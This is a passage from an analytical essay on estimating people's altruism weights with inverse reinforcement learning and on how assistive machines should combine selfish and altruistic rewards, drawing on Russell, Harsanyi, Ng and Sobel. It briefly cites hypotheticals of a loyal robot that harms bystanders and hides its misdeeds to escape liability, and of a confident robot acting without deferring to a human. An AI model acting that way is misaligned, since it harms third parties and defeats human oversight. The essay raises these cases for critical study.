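A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a donated unit keeps the other agent from running out of money for one more step, but may make the donor run out one step sooner, which would lower the donor's reward by 2. Donating is worthwhile if the chance of running out sooner is below 13.5 per cent with a weight of 0.27, or below 4 per cent with a weight of 0.08. The larger weight is bound to produce more donations because of how the agent calculates, so the result is very little evidence about people.

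No people took part in the donation task or played in the new kitchens. The researchers converted "other player holding an onion" to "other agent has money" and "onions in own pot" to "I have money" by hand. A person who shares onions in a game might not share money. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this, and cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

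Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, said he expects the approach to scale with more data, and more varied data, from each culture (University of Washington, 2025). More variety could help a great deal, but more recordings of the same game would not show what the weights measure.

### What the weights measure

Participants received $2 regardless of how many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion lost them points and time but did not reduce their pay. The scale sets the value of a participant's own onions at 1, so the weight on their partner's onions also depends on how much they value their own. Suppose two people both value their partner having an onion at 0.1, but one values an onion in their own pot at 1 and the other, who finds the game dull, values it at 0.37. Their scaled weights would be 0.1 and 0.27, although they care equally about their partner. The researchers acknowledge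 that paying people for each soup might have changed the difference between the groups.

The Latino group also had a higher proportion of men (48 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in the White group), and men shared about 10 per cent more than women. According to the study's appendix, the gender effect was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. But the IRL models used the unadjusted recordings, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may be due to gender.

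Even within one group, people could have had several reasons to share:

- They may have wanted their partner to make more soup.
- They may have found the calls for help hard to ignore, like the householders who gave to a charity collector at the door but would have preferred not to meet one.
- They may have followed a rule that whoever has the easier job should help.

All three reasons favoured the same action in the first round. The program called for help only when it was empty-handed, so a participant who merely disliked the calls would also have been better off when the program had an onion. None of the 18 numbers indicated whether the program had just called. If participants shared to stop the calls, the model could fit that behaviour only with the features it had, such as an onion on the counter, so the sharing would look like concern for the partner.

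The second round provides the best evidence about motives, because chance decided which half of the participants received help. Participants whose partner had helped them roughly doubled their sharing between the first round and the third, while the others shared about as much as before. Both groups had experienced the harder kitchen, so knowing what a disadvantage was like was not enough to make people more generous.

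Being helped may have made participants grateful, taught them that sharing was normal in this game, or simply shown them what the counter was for. Whatever the reason, a weight estimated from the first round would have been out of date by the third for half of the participants. This fits Charness and Rabin's finding that the weight people give someone else depends on how that person has behaved.

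### Estimating how much drivers care about each other

Drivers also have to decide whether to give something up for a stranger, for example by slowing down to let another car merge. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated this willingness from recordings of an American motorway. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses concern for others as an angle, φ:

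total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

A driver with an angle of 0° is selfish, and one with an angle of 45° weighs both drivers' rewards equally. At 90° only the other driver's reward counts, and at −45° the driver wants to do better than the other. For angles φ between −90° and 90°, λ equals tan φ, so a λ of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of about 15°.

Their method has four steps:

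1. Use IRL to learn from recorded driving how drivers weigh such things as delay, comfort and distance from other cars.
2. For each possible angle, calculate the paths the cars would take if each driver responded as well as possible to the others.
3. Compare these paths with the real ones. The closer the match, the more probable the angle.
4. Repeat the comparison as the cars move, so that the estimate can change.

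They tested the method on 92 merges. The table gives the average squared error in the predicted positions, relative to a model in which drivers treat other cars as moving obstacles.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Other cars are moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other but are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each driver has one fixed angle during the merge | 0.821 |
| Each driver's angle can change during the merge | 0.753 |

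Schwarting and colleagues describe the last result as a 25 per cent improvement. That figure is for squared errors, so the predictions are typically about 13 per cent closer to the car's real position. Most of the gain came from adding the angle, so the angle captures something about how people drive. But a model with an adjustable number for each driver will usually fit better than one without, whatever the number represents.

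The angle changes during a merge in ways that give some reason to doubt that it represents concern for others. In one example, the driver in the main lane appeared selfish two seconds into the recording and left no room for the merging car. Three seconds later the driver dropped back and appeared more prosocial, then closed the gap after the merge and appeared selfish again. The driver is unlikely to have started and stopped caring about a stranger within a few seconds, and may instead have noticed the other car late or slowed down to avoid a crash. If the learned reward gives too little weight to a driver's own safety, the method will count caution as concern for others.

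Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, by a statistically significant margin. But a merging driver has to move over before the lane ends, while a driver in the main lane can wait. The same person might look competitive on the slip road and prosocial a minute later in the main lane. Researchers would need to watch the same people in both positions to tell whether the difference comes from their character or their circumstances.

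In a simulation where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other. Before and after that, it was uncertain and drifted away from 80°.

*SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises two further objections. A reckless driver who cares little about anyone, including themselves, can get the same angle as a selfish driver who cares a lot about their own safety. The formula also assumes that drivers care about everything the other driver wants, although they can rarely know where that driver is trying to go. Tian and colleagues therefore limit a driver's concern to things that are easier to guess, such as the other person's safety and comfort. This change is sensible, but they use it to generate simulated traffic, not to measure real drivers' concern.

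### Other explanations for the same driving

Researchers still infer social value orientation from driving. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, estimates it with maximum-entropy IRL to predict where cars will go. But models based on other motives have also improved predictions.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the same public collection as Schwarting and colleagues to model how drivers communicate during lane changes. Their model rewards drivers for making their intentions clear and for finding out what the other driver wants. For lane changes that drivers had to make, it reduced prediction error by up to 20 per cent compared with a version without communication. A driver who drops back may therefore be signalling or testing the other driver's reaction. The model also penalises making other cars brake, so it does not rule out concern for other drivers.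 Li and colleagues also gave questionnaires to people who drove in a simulator, and the answers correlated with the communication preferences the model had inferred. More studies should include this check.

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, assumes that drivers are self-interested and predicts when drivers on German motorways will cut into a small gap in front of another car. The best models were right more than 75 per cent of the time overall. When they predicted a cut-in, they were right up to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier model with hand-written rewards. The improvement came from learning the rewards from data, without adding an altruistic reward. This does not show that the drivers were selfish, because Song chose especially competitive situations and did not compare the models with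 one that included concern for others.

These percentages are not comparable because each study used a different baseline, but they do show that better predictions are weak evidence for a particular motive. To support the claim that drivers care about each other, a model that includes concern for others would have to predict driving more accurately than good models of caution and communication in situations where their predictions differ.

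### People with no stable weight

In the largest recent study of this kind, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games with a shared pot of money. They first grouped people whose contributions rose and fell in similar ways, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then used a form of IRL in which each person can switch between two reward functions, one that leads to cooperation and one that leads to keeping the money.

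Some groups cooperated throughout and some hardly ever did, as earlier studies had found. But Hausladen and colleagues classed 21.4 per cent of the participants as Switchers, who changed between the two reward functions almost every other round. Their contributions were only weakly related to what the rest of their group gave. A single λ would describe these people badly because it would average their generous and selfish rounds into a moderate concern for others that they never showed.

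Hausladen and colleagues interpret the switching as a distinct way of making decisions, in which people keep trying out both strategies. This is possible, but someone who tossed a coin each round to decide whether to give a lot or a little would produce much the same pattern. Switchers made up 41 per cent of participants in games of 7 rounds, 34 per cent in games of 10, 10 per cent in games of 20 and none in games of 30. The researchers suggest that people settle on a strategy as they gain experience. The evidence is indirect, because these percentages come from different people in different experiments.

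The stable groups are not much easier to interpret. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that people with different motives may contribute in similar ways. A steady cooperator may care about the group, expect others to cooperate in return, or misunderstand the game.

### How a study could separate the motives

The cooking game would need only modest changes to do this. The table gives the effect each change should have on someone who shares for only one of the three reasons:

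| Change to the game | Wants the partner to do well | Reacts to the calls | Thinks the chef with the easier job should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's soups are worth twice as much | Shares more | No change | No change |
| The partner never calls | No change | Shares less | No change |
| Both kitchens are equally easy, but a shared onion helps the partner as much as before | No change | No change | Shares less |

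The researchers would have to make these changes at random and tell participants about them. They should also pay participants for each soup they deliver, so that sharing has a known cost. If they paid the partner too, the partner could be another person, and the two could swap roles between rounds.

Changing partners would also help. Villin and Dimitrakakis showed that watching people in different groups can separate their own rewards from their altruism, under assumptions that nobody has yet tested on human data. One assumption is that each person gives every partner the same weight. A cooking study could test this by pairing each participant with several partners who gain different amounts from an onion. It should include both partners who have helped the participant earlier and partners who have not, since the second round of the original game suggests that earlier help makes a large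 difference.

Each participant would also need to make many more choices. The 2,958 traces amount to about ten per person. Someone who shares 16 per cent of their onions has about a 17 per cent chance of sharing none of ten, and would then look completely selfish. With a hundred choices per person, researchers could estimate weights for individuals instead of relying on group averages.

Finally, the same people should do the donation task with real money. If the weights measure a general concern for others, they should predict who donates more, including within a single cultural group. If someone shares onions only because the partner keeps calling, their weight should predict little about donations to a person who never asks.

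## What a machine should do with selfish and altruistic rewards

Even a machine with accurate estimates of Ana's own reward and her λ would need a rule for acting on them. The simplest rule, adopting Ana's reward function as the machine's own, fails. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that watches someone in the morning. The robot uses IRL to infer correctly that the person wants coffee, but if it adopted this reward, it would try to get coffee for itself.

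The problem arises when the reward refers to whoever is acting. If Ana's reward gives 1 for "I have coffee", copying it into a robot rewards the robot for having coffee itself. Writing the reward as "Ana has coffee" fixes this. Rohin, who summarised this work in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that Ana and the robot are both part of the environment, so a reward can count Ana's coffee without counting the robot's.

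The same mistake does more harm when λ is involved. Written in the first person, Ana's total reward is "my own outcomes plus λ times the other person's". A robot that copied this formula would put its own outcomes first and give Ana's the weight she gives Ben's. With a λ of 0.4, it would charge its battery, worth 3 to itself, before cooking Ana a dinner worth 7 to her, because the dinner would add only 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 to its total reward.

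### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the remedy as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did, and the robot updates its probabilities. Researchers now call these assistance games. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that the robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own.

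Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person gains by teaching the robot, even if that means giving up some immediate reward. In an example from Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI*, a paperclip is worth $0.49 to the human and a staple $0.51. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot, which knows only that the two values add up to $1, can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

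If the human were acting alone, the best choice would be to make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would infer a general preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, worth only $1.00, the robot infers that the values are close and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. An IRL program that assumed the human chose only for immediate value would miss the information the choice was meant to convey.

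Uncertainty is also a reason for the robot to ask before acting. Suppose passing an onion lowers Ana's own reward by 2 and raises Ben's by 5, and the robot assigns equal probability to her λ being 0.9 or 0. Passing the onion then changes her total reward by either 2.5 or −2, an average of 0.25. If the robot asks first and Ana answers correctly, it passes the onion only when λ is 0.9, and the average rises to 1.25.

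This is a version of the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Rohin explains that waiting is always among the best options if the human never makes a mistake. If the human often makes mistakes, a fairly confident robot may do better by going ahead. A robot that is wrongly certain of Ana's λ is worse, because it expects to gain nothing by asking. If it is sure that her λ is 0.9 when the true value is zero, it will give away her onion and she will lose 2 every time.

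### Machines that are too loyal or too impartial

In the basic game the robot serves one person. If that person is Ana, Ben's dinner matters to the robot only as much as she cares about it, and if her λ is zero it doesn't matter at all. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a loyal robot whose owner, Harriet, is indifferent to other people. It would jump the queue at the supermarket and, on the way home, walk past someone having a heart attack so that her ice cream didn't melt. Making Harriet legally liable would not solve the problem, because the robot would then have a reason to make its misdeeds undetectable.

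Such robots would also help selfish people most, since a selfish owner's robot could use plans that a kinder owner's robot would reject. In Rohin's example, Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, so her robot arranges for Ivan to be even later. Rohin is less worried about this than Russell is, because if everyone had such a robot, people might still be able to punish bad behaviour much as they do now.

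A robot that cared equally about everyone would have the opposite fault. Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry to find her new robot leaving for Somalia, where people need its help more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help no one. Russell suggests that robots will need some loyalty to their owners, perhaps in proportion to what the owners paid, and that society might compensate owners for the time their robots spend helping others.

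How much weight a machine gives Ben is therefore a design decision, separate from how much weight Ana gives him. The two weights are equal only if the machine serves Ana alone and adopts all her concerns unchanged. If it serves both of them, the designer must also decide which rewards to add up.

### Counting Ben twice

Suppose a machine must choose between two options for Ana and Ben, and their rewards are on a common scale. Ana's weight on Ben is 1, and Ben's weight on Ana is 0.

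| | Ana's own reward | Ben's own reward | Sum of own rewards | Ana's total reward | Ben's total reward | Sum of total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Option Y | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Adding up own rewards favours X, and adding up total rewards favours Y. The second sum counts Ben's 4 once for him and again because Ana cares about him. In general, adding up total rewards multiplies each person's own reward by 1 plus the weights that everyone else puts on that person, so someone with many friends counts for more than someone with none.

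Ana's concern for Ben does not justify choosing Y. She prefers X, by 6 to 4, even after taking that concern into account, yet her concern has helped Y beat X.

Giving each person the same amount of weight to distribute makes the problem worse. Ana would divide hers equally between herself and Ben, while Ben would keep all of his. X would then score 3 and Y 6.

Russell considers a similar case, in which a robot adds up the total rewards of a nice person and a selfish one, and the nice person typically ends up with less. Russell argues that the nice person would be at peace with this and would even resist a transfer from the selfish one, but that doesn't follow from the model. Suppose the machine has ten onions to divide, and each person's own reward is the square root of the number they get. The sum of total rewards is highest when Ben gets eight and Ana gets two, which gives Ana a total of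 4.24. An equal split would give her 4.47, so she would want three more onions.

The same is true whenever the machine has found the best division and could shift it slightly either way. A tiny transfer from the selfish person to the nice one leaves the sum unchanged but makes the selfish person worse off, so it must make the nice one better off. Russell uses the example of a parent and a newborn to make the outcome seem more natural. But even a parent with a λ of 2 would give the baby eight of the ten onions, while the machine would give it nine.

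The philosopher Allan Gibbard has a similar example about a cake, which *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel, 1998) develops further. Iago wants the whole cake, and Desdemona wants to divide it equally because that is fair. Splitting the difference between their wishes gives Iago three-quarters. If Desdemona then accepts this as the fair result and wants only a quarter, splitting the difference again leaves her with an eighth, and further rounds shrink her share towards nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow admitted he had no coherent answer to Gibbard's problem, although "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable".

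### Concern that changes how a person feels

Some of what looks like double counting is legitimate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (not the Ng who worked on IRL with Russell) distinguishes two ways of caring about others in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). In the "minding" effect, another person's welfare changes how happy you are. In the "concerning" effect, you are willing to help even though it leaves you less happy.

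To show that the second effect exists, Ng imagines that the Devil offers you two buttons. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt and warm glow cannot affect you. Ng expects that most people would still press the second button.

Ng argues that a social decision should count minding but not concerning. Suppose that one of two people must die, and only one of them has close relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope that the one with relatives survives. The relatives' grief is real suffering, which the sum of people's welfare would otherwise leave out. Pure concern adds nothing, because the sum already includes the welfare of the person someone is concerned about.

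This is a sensible distinction, but IRL cannot make it. If Ana's λ of 1 is pure concern, X is better by 6 to 4. If instead Ben's dinner makes her happier by 1 for every unit he gains, Y gives each of them 4 units of happiness and is better by 8 to 6. Her everyday choices would be the same in both cases, so the machine could not learn from them which option to pick.

### Malice and envy

Some people put a negative weight on another person's reward, so a machine that adds up everyone's total rewards would count their dislike against that person. Suppose three flatmates each put a weight of −0.5 on Ben's reward, and ruining his dinner would lower his reward by 4. Each flatmate would gain 2, and the machine would ruin the dinner because their combined gain of 6 is greater than Ben's loss.

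The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that preferences arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count. Harsanyi was a utilitarian, who held that morality means promoting the satisfaction of everyone's preferences, with this exception. Utilitarian duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, so their other preferences count as usual.

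The dinner example is a strong reason to side with Harsanyi and exclude malicious pleasure. If such pleasure counts, whether the machine protects Ben depends on how many people dislike him. A consistent utilitarian might still object that a sadist's pleasure is as real as any other. Harsanyi acknowledges that J. J. C. Smart disagreed with him, and Ng's rule seems to count the pleasure too, since it changes how happy the sadist is.

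Russell broadly agrees with Harsanyi, and the slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* propose to "zero out" negative altruism, including pride and envy. Russell is more hesitant in *Human Compatible*, because envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was quite happy because his neighbour had lost more.

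Much ordinary spending is also about status. People value cars, houses and degrees partly for being better or scarcer than what others have, which is why the economist Fred Hirsch's term "positional goods" partly applies to them. One person can rise in rank only if someone else falls.

Envy and pride behave mathematically much like malice. Suppose Ana dislikes being behind Ben and enjoys being ahead of him, with strength 0.5 in both cases:

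Ana's total reward = her own − 0.5 × (Ben's own − her own) = 1.5 × her own − 0.5 × Ben's own

If Ben cares only about himself, adding his reward to Ana's total reward gives 1.5 times her selfish reward plus 0.5 times his, so her envy makes her count three times as much as he does. If they were equally envious, the extra terms would cancel and the sum would be fair. A machine that adds up total rewards therefore favours the more envious person over the kinder one.

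Setting Ana's λ to zero removes only half of this advantage, because it deletes the −0.5 but leaves the 1.5. Ana still counts 1.5 times as much as Ben. Correcting that too would require knowing that part of her apparent desire for a good dinner was really a desire for a better one than Ben's.

Envy can also hide affection. Suppose Ana cares about Ben with a weight of 0.3 and envies him with a weight of 0.5. Her net weight on him is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and a machine that replaces it with zero discards her affection along with her envy. If she cared more (0.5) and envied less (0.2), the net weight would be 0.3. Because that is positive, the machine would leave it unchanged, even though it still includes envy. Russell recognises that someone who cares a lot but is envious is hard to distinguish from someone who cares a little and isn't.

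Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in milder forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. A machine that ignored Ana's pride in her cooking might have no reason to let her win a soup competition. These are good reasons to be more cautious about discounting envy than malice. A machine can refuse to harm one person for another's satisfaction without a precise estimate of anyone's λ. But to remove all concern for status from a reward function, it would have to separate that concern from the person's other rewards, and behaviour rarely reveals how to do so.

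### Counting only own rewards

The simplest way to avoid both double counting and malice is to count each person's own reward once and ignore all the λs. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar idea. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he separated personal preferences, about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. Giving everyone equal consideration means respecting only their personal preferences. Otherwise Ben's share would depend partly on what other people think he should have.

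Excluding every preference about other people goes too far if it also excludes feelings. Ng objects that a mother's grief for her child may hurt her more than starvation would, and a machine that dismissed her grief as external would ignore one of the worst things that can happen to her. A person's own rewards must therefore include how they feel about what happens to other people.

This rule can also block a choice that everyone supports. Suppose a parent with a λ of 2 wants to give up 3 so that a child gains 2. The parent's total reward rises by 1 and the child's by 2, but the sum of their own rewards falls by 1, so the machine would block the choice. This conflicts with one of Harsanyi's axioms, that an option is morally better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Yet Ng reports that Harsanyi later wanted to exclude all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

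The machine can avoid most of this conflict by letting people decide what to give each other. It can use the parent's and child's own rewards to decide what each receives, and then let the parent give some away. This way, it does not count the parent's love as a reason to give the parent less.

Sobel's deeper objection is that someone might rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than boost their career, even if the forest does nothing for their own well-being. If the machine counts only own rewards, it ignores what this person cares about most. Sobel proposes letting people decide which of their concerns should count, once they understand how the machine will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona, knowing that Iago's wishes already count in full, could ask for the whole cake without being greedy. The person who cares about the rainforest could put all their weight on saving it.

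Sobel's proposal handles both cases well, though people could misstate their concerns to get a better result. It also needs more than IRL, because Ana's behaviour shows what she would do if the decision were hers, which may differ from what she would submit as input to a procedure that also counts Ben. The machine would have to explain the procedure and ask her.

When a machine divides things among several people, the best starting point seems to be to count each person's own rewards and let people decide for themselves what to give. λ still matters, because the machine infers λ and own rewards from the same behaviour, so an error in one causes an error in the other. Suppose Ana shares with Ben because her λ is 0.88, even though this lowers her own reward by 3, and the machine wrongly attributes her sharing to a warm glow of 4.39. A neighbour offers to feed Ben instead, which would lower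 the neighbour's own reward by 1.

| Who feeds Ben | True sum of own rewards | Sum the machine calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −3 + 5 = 2 | −3 + 4.39 + 5 = 6.39 |
| The neighbour | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

The machine will leave the job to Ana because it wrongly infers that she enjoys it. If it made the opposite error, it would send the neighbour and deprive a warm-glow giver of something she values.

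### Counting everything people care about

The best argument for adding up total rewards is that the machine doesn't have to decide which of a person's concerns are legitimate. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, what is good for someone is ultimately judged by what they want, after correcting for mistakes of fact and reasoning. People often care more about a child or a forest than about anything in their own lives. Adding up total rewards also never overrules a unanimous choice, so it would approve the parent's sacrifice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies maximising people's combined preferences as a common view of how AI should serve several people.

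But a machine can respect Ana's concern for Ben without counting his interests twice. When Ana chooses for herself, her λ is the weight she gives his interests relative to her own. A machine choosing for both of them already gives his interests full weight. If it also applies her λ, it counts them again, which she never intended, and in the choice between X and Y this works against her.

An error in λ can change which option the machine chooses. X scores 6 and Y scores 4 × (1 + λ), so the machine switches from X to Y when λ passes 0.5. If Ana's λ is 0.2 but the machine estimates 0.8, it will score Y at 7.2 instead of 4.8 and wrongly choose it over X. This error of 0.6 in λ is about the typical error of the best method in Villin and Dimitrakakis's random games.

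Larger groups make this worse, because Ben's multiplier includes everyone's weight on him. If the machine overestimates the weights of nine other people by 0.1 each, Ben's multiplier is 0.9 too high. Random errors would partly cancel, but people who are polite to Ben in public could produce errors in the same direction.

### Copying a community's altruism

A machine could instead give other people's rewards the average weight that the community it serves gives them. In Ana's kitchen, it would maximise her own reward plus the community's average λ times Ben's own reward. Designers might try to learn this weight in the way that Oliveira and colleagues learned weights from their two groups of players.

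This has practical advantages. The machine would still work mainly for Ana, so she would have a reason to buy it, but it would help a neighbour having a heart attack if most people there would. Others would know roughly what to expect from it. It would also avoid imposing one society's idea of generosity on another, and designers would not have to invent a number.

The weakness is that what people usually do may be wrong. Russell points out that nobody today would want to adopt the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and that future generations may find some of our attitudes repulsive. If a community is generous to its members but hostile to a minority, the machine would copy the hostility. Russell's machines would learn people's preferences in order to serve them, without imitating their behaviour, so they could learn from sadists without becoming sadistic.

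A supporter could answer that designers can copy a community's generosity and still forbid negative weights. This compromise is reasonable, but it requires designers to judge which local attitudes to keep, and copying was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary. If they reject hostility, they also need a reason not to correct indifference.

An error in the community's λ affects everyone whose machine uses it. Suppose passing an onion reduces the owner's reward by 2 and increases someone else's by 5, so it is worthwhile if λ is above 0.4. If the community's true average is 0.45 but the researchers estimate 0.35, every machine will keep the onion. Across a thousand such choices, the owners avoid losing 2,000 in total, and the people the machines could have helped miss out on 5,000. Separate errors about a thousand owners would at least make some machines help too much and others too little.

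People's average level of altruism might also change once machines start using an estimate of it. Russell suggests that people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines may become more altruistic themselves. Machines that only matched the present average would not set that example, and if the estimate were too low, people might learn from them to be less generous.
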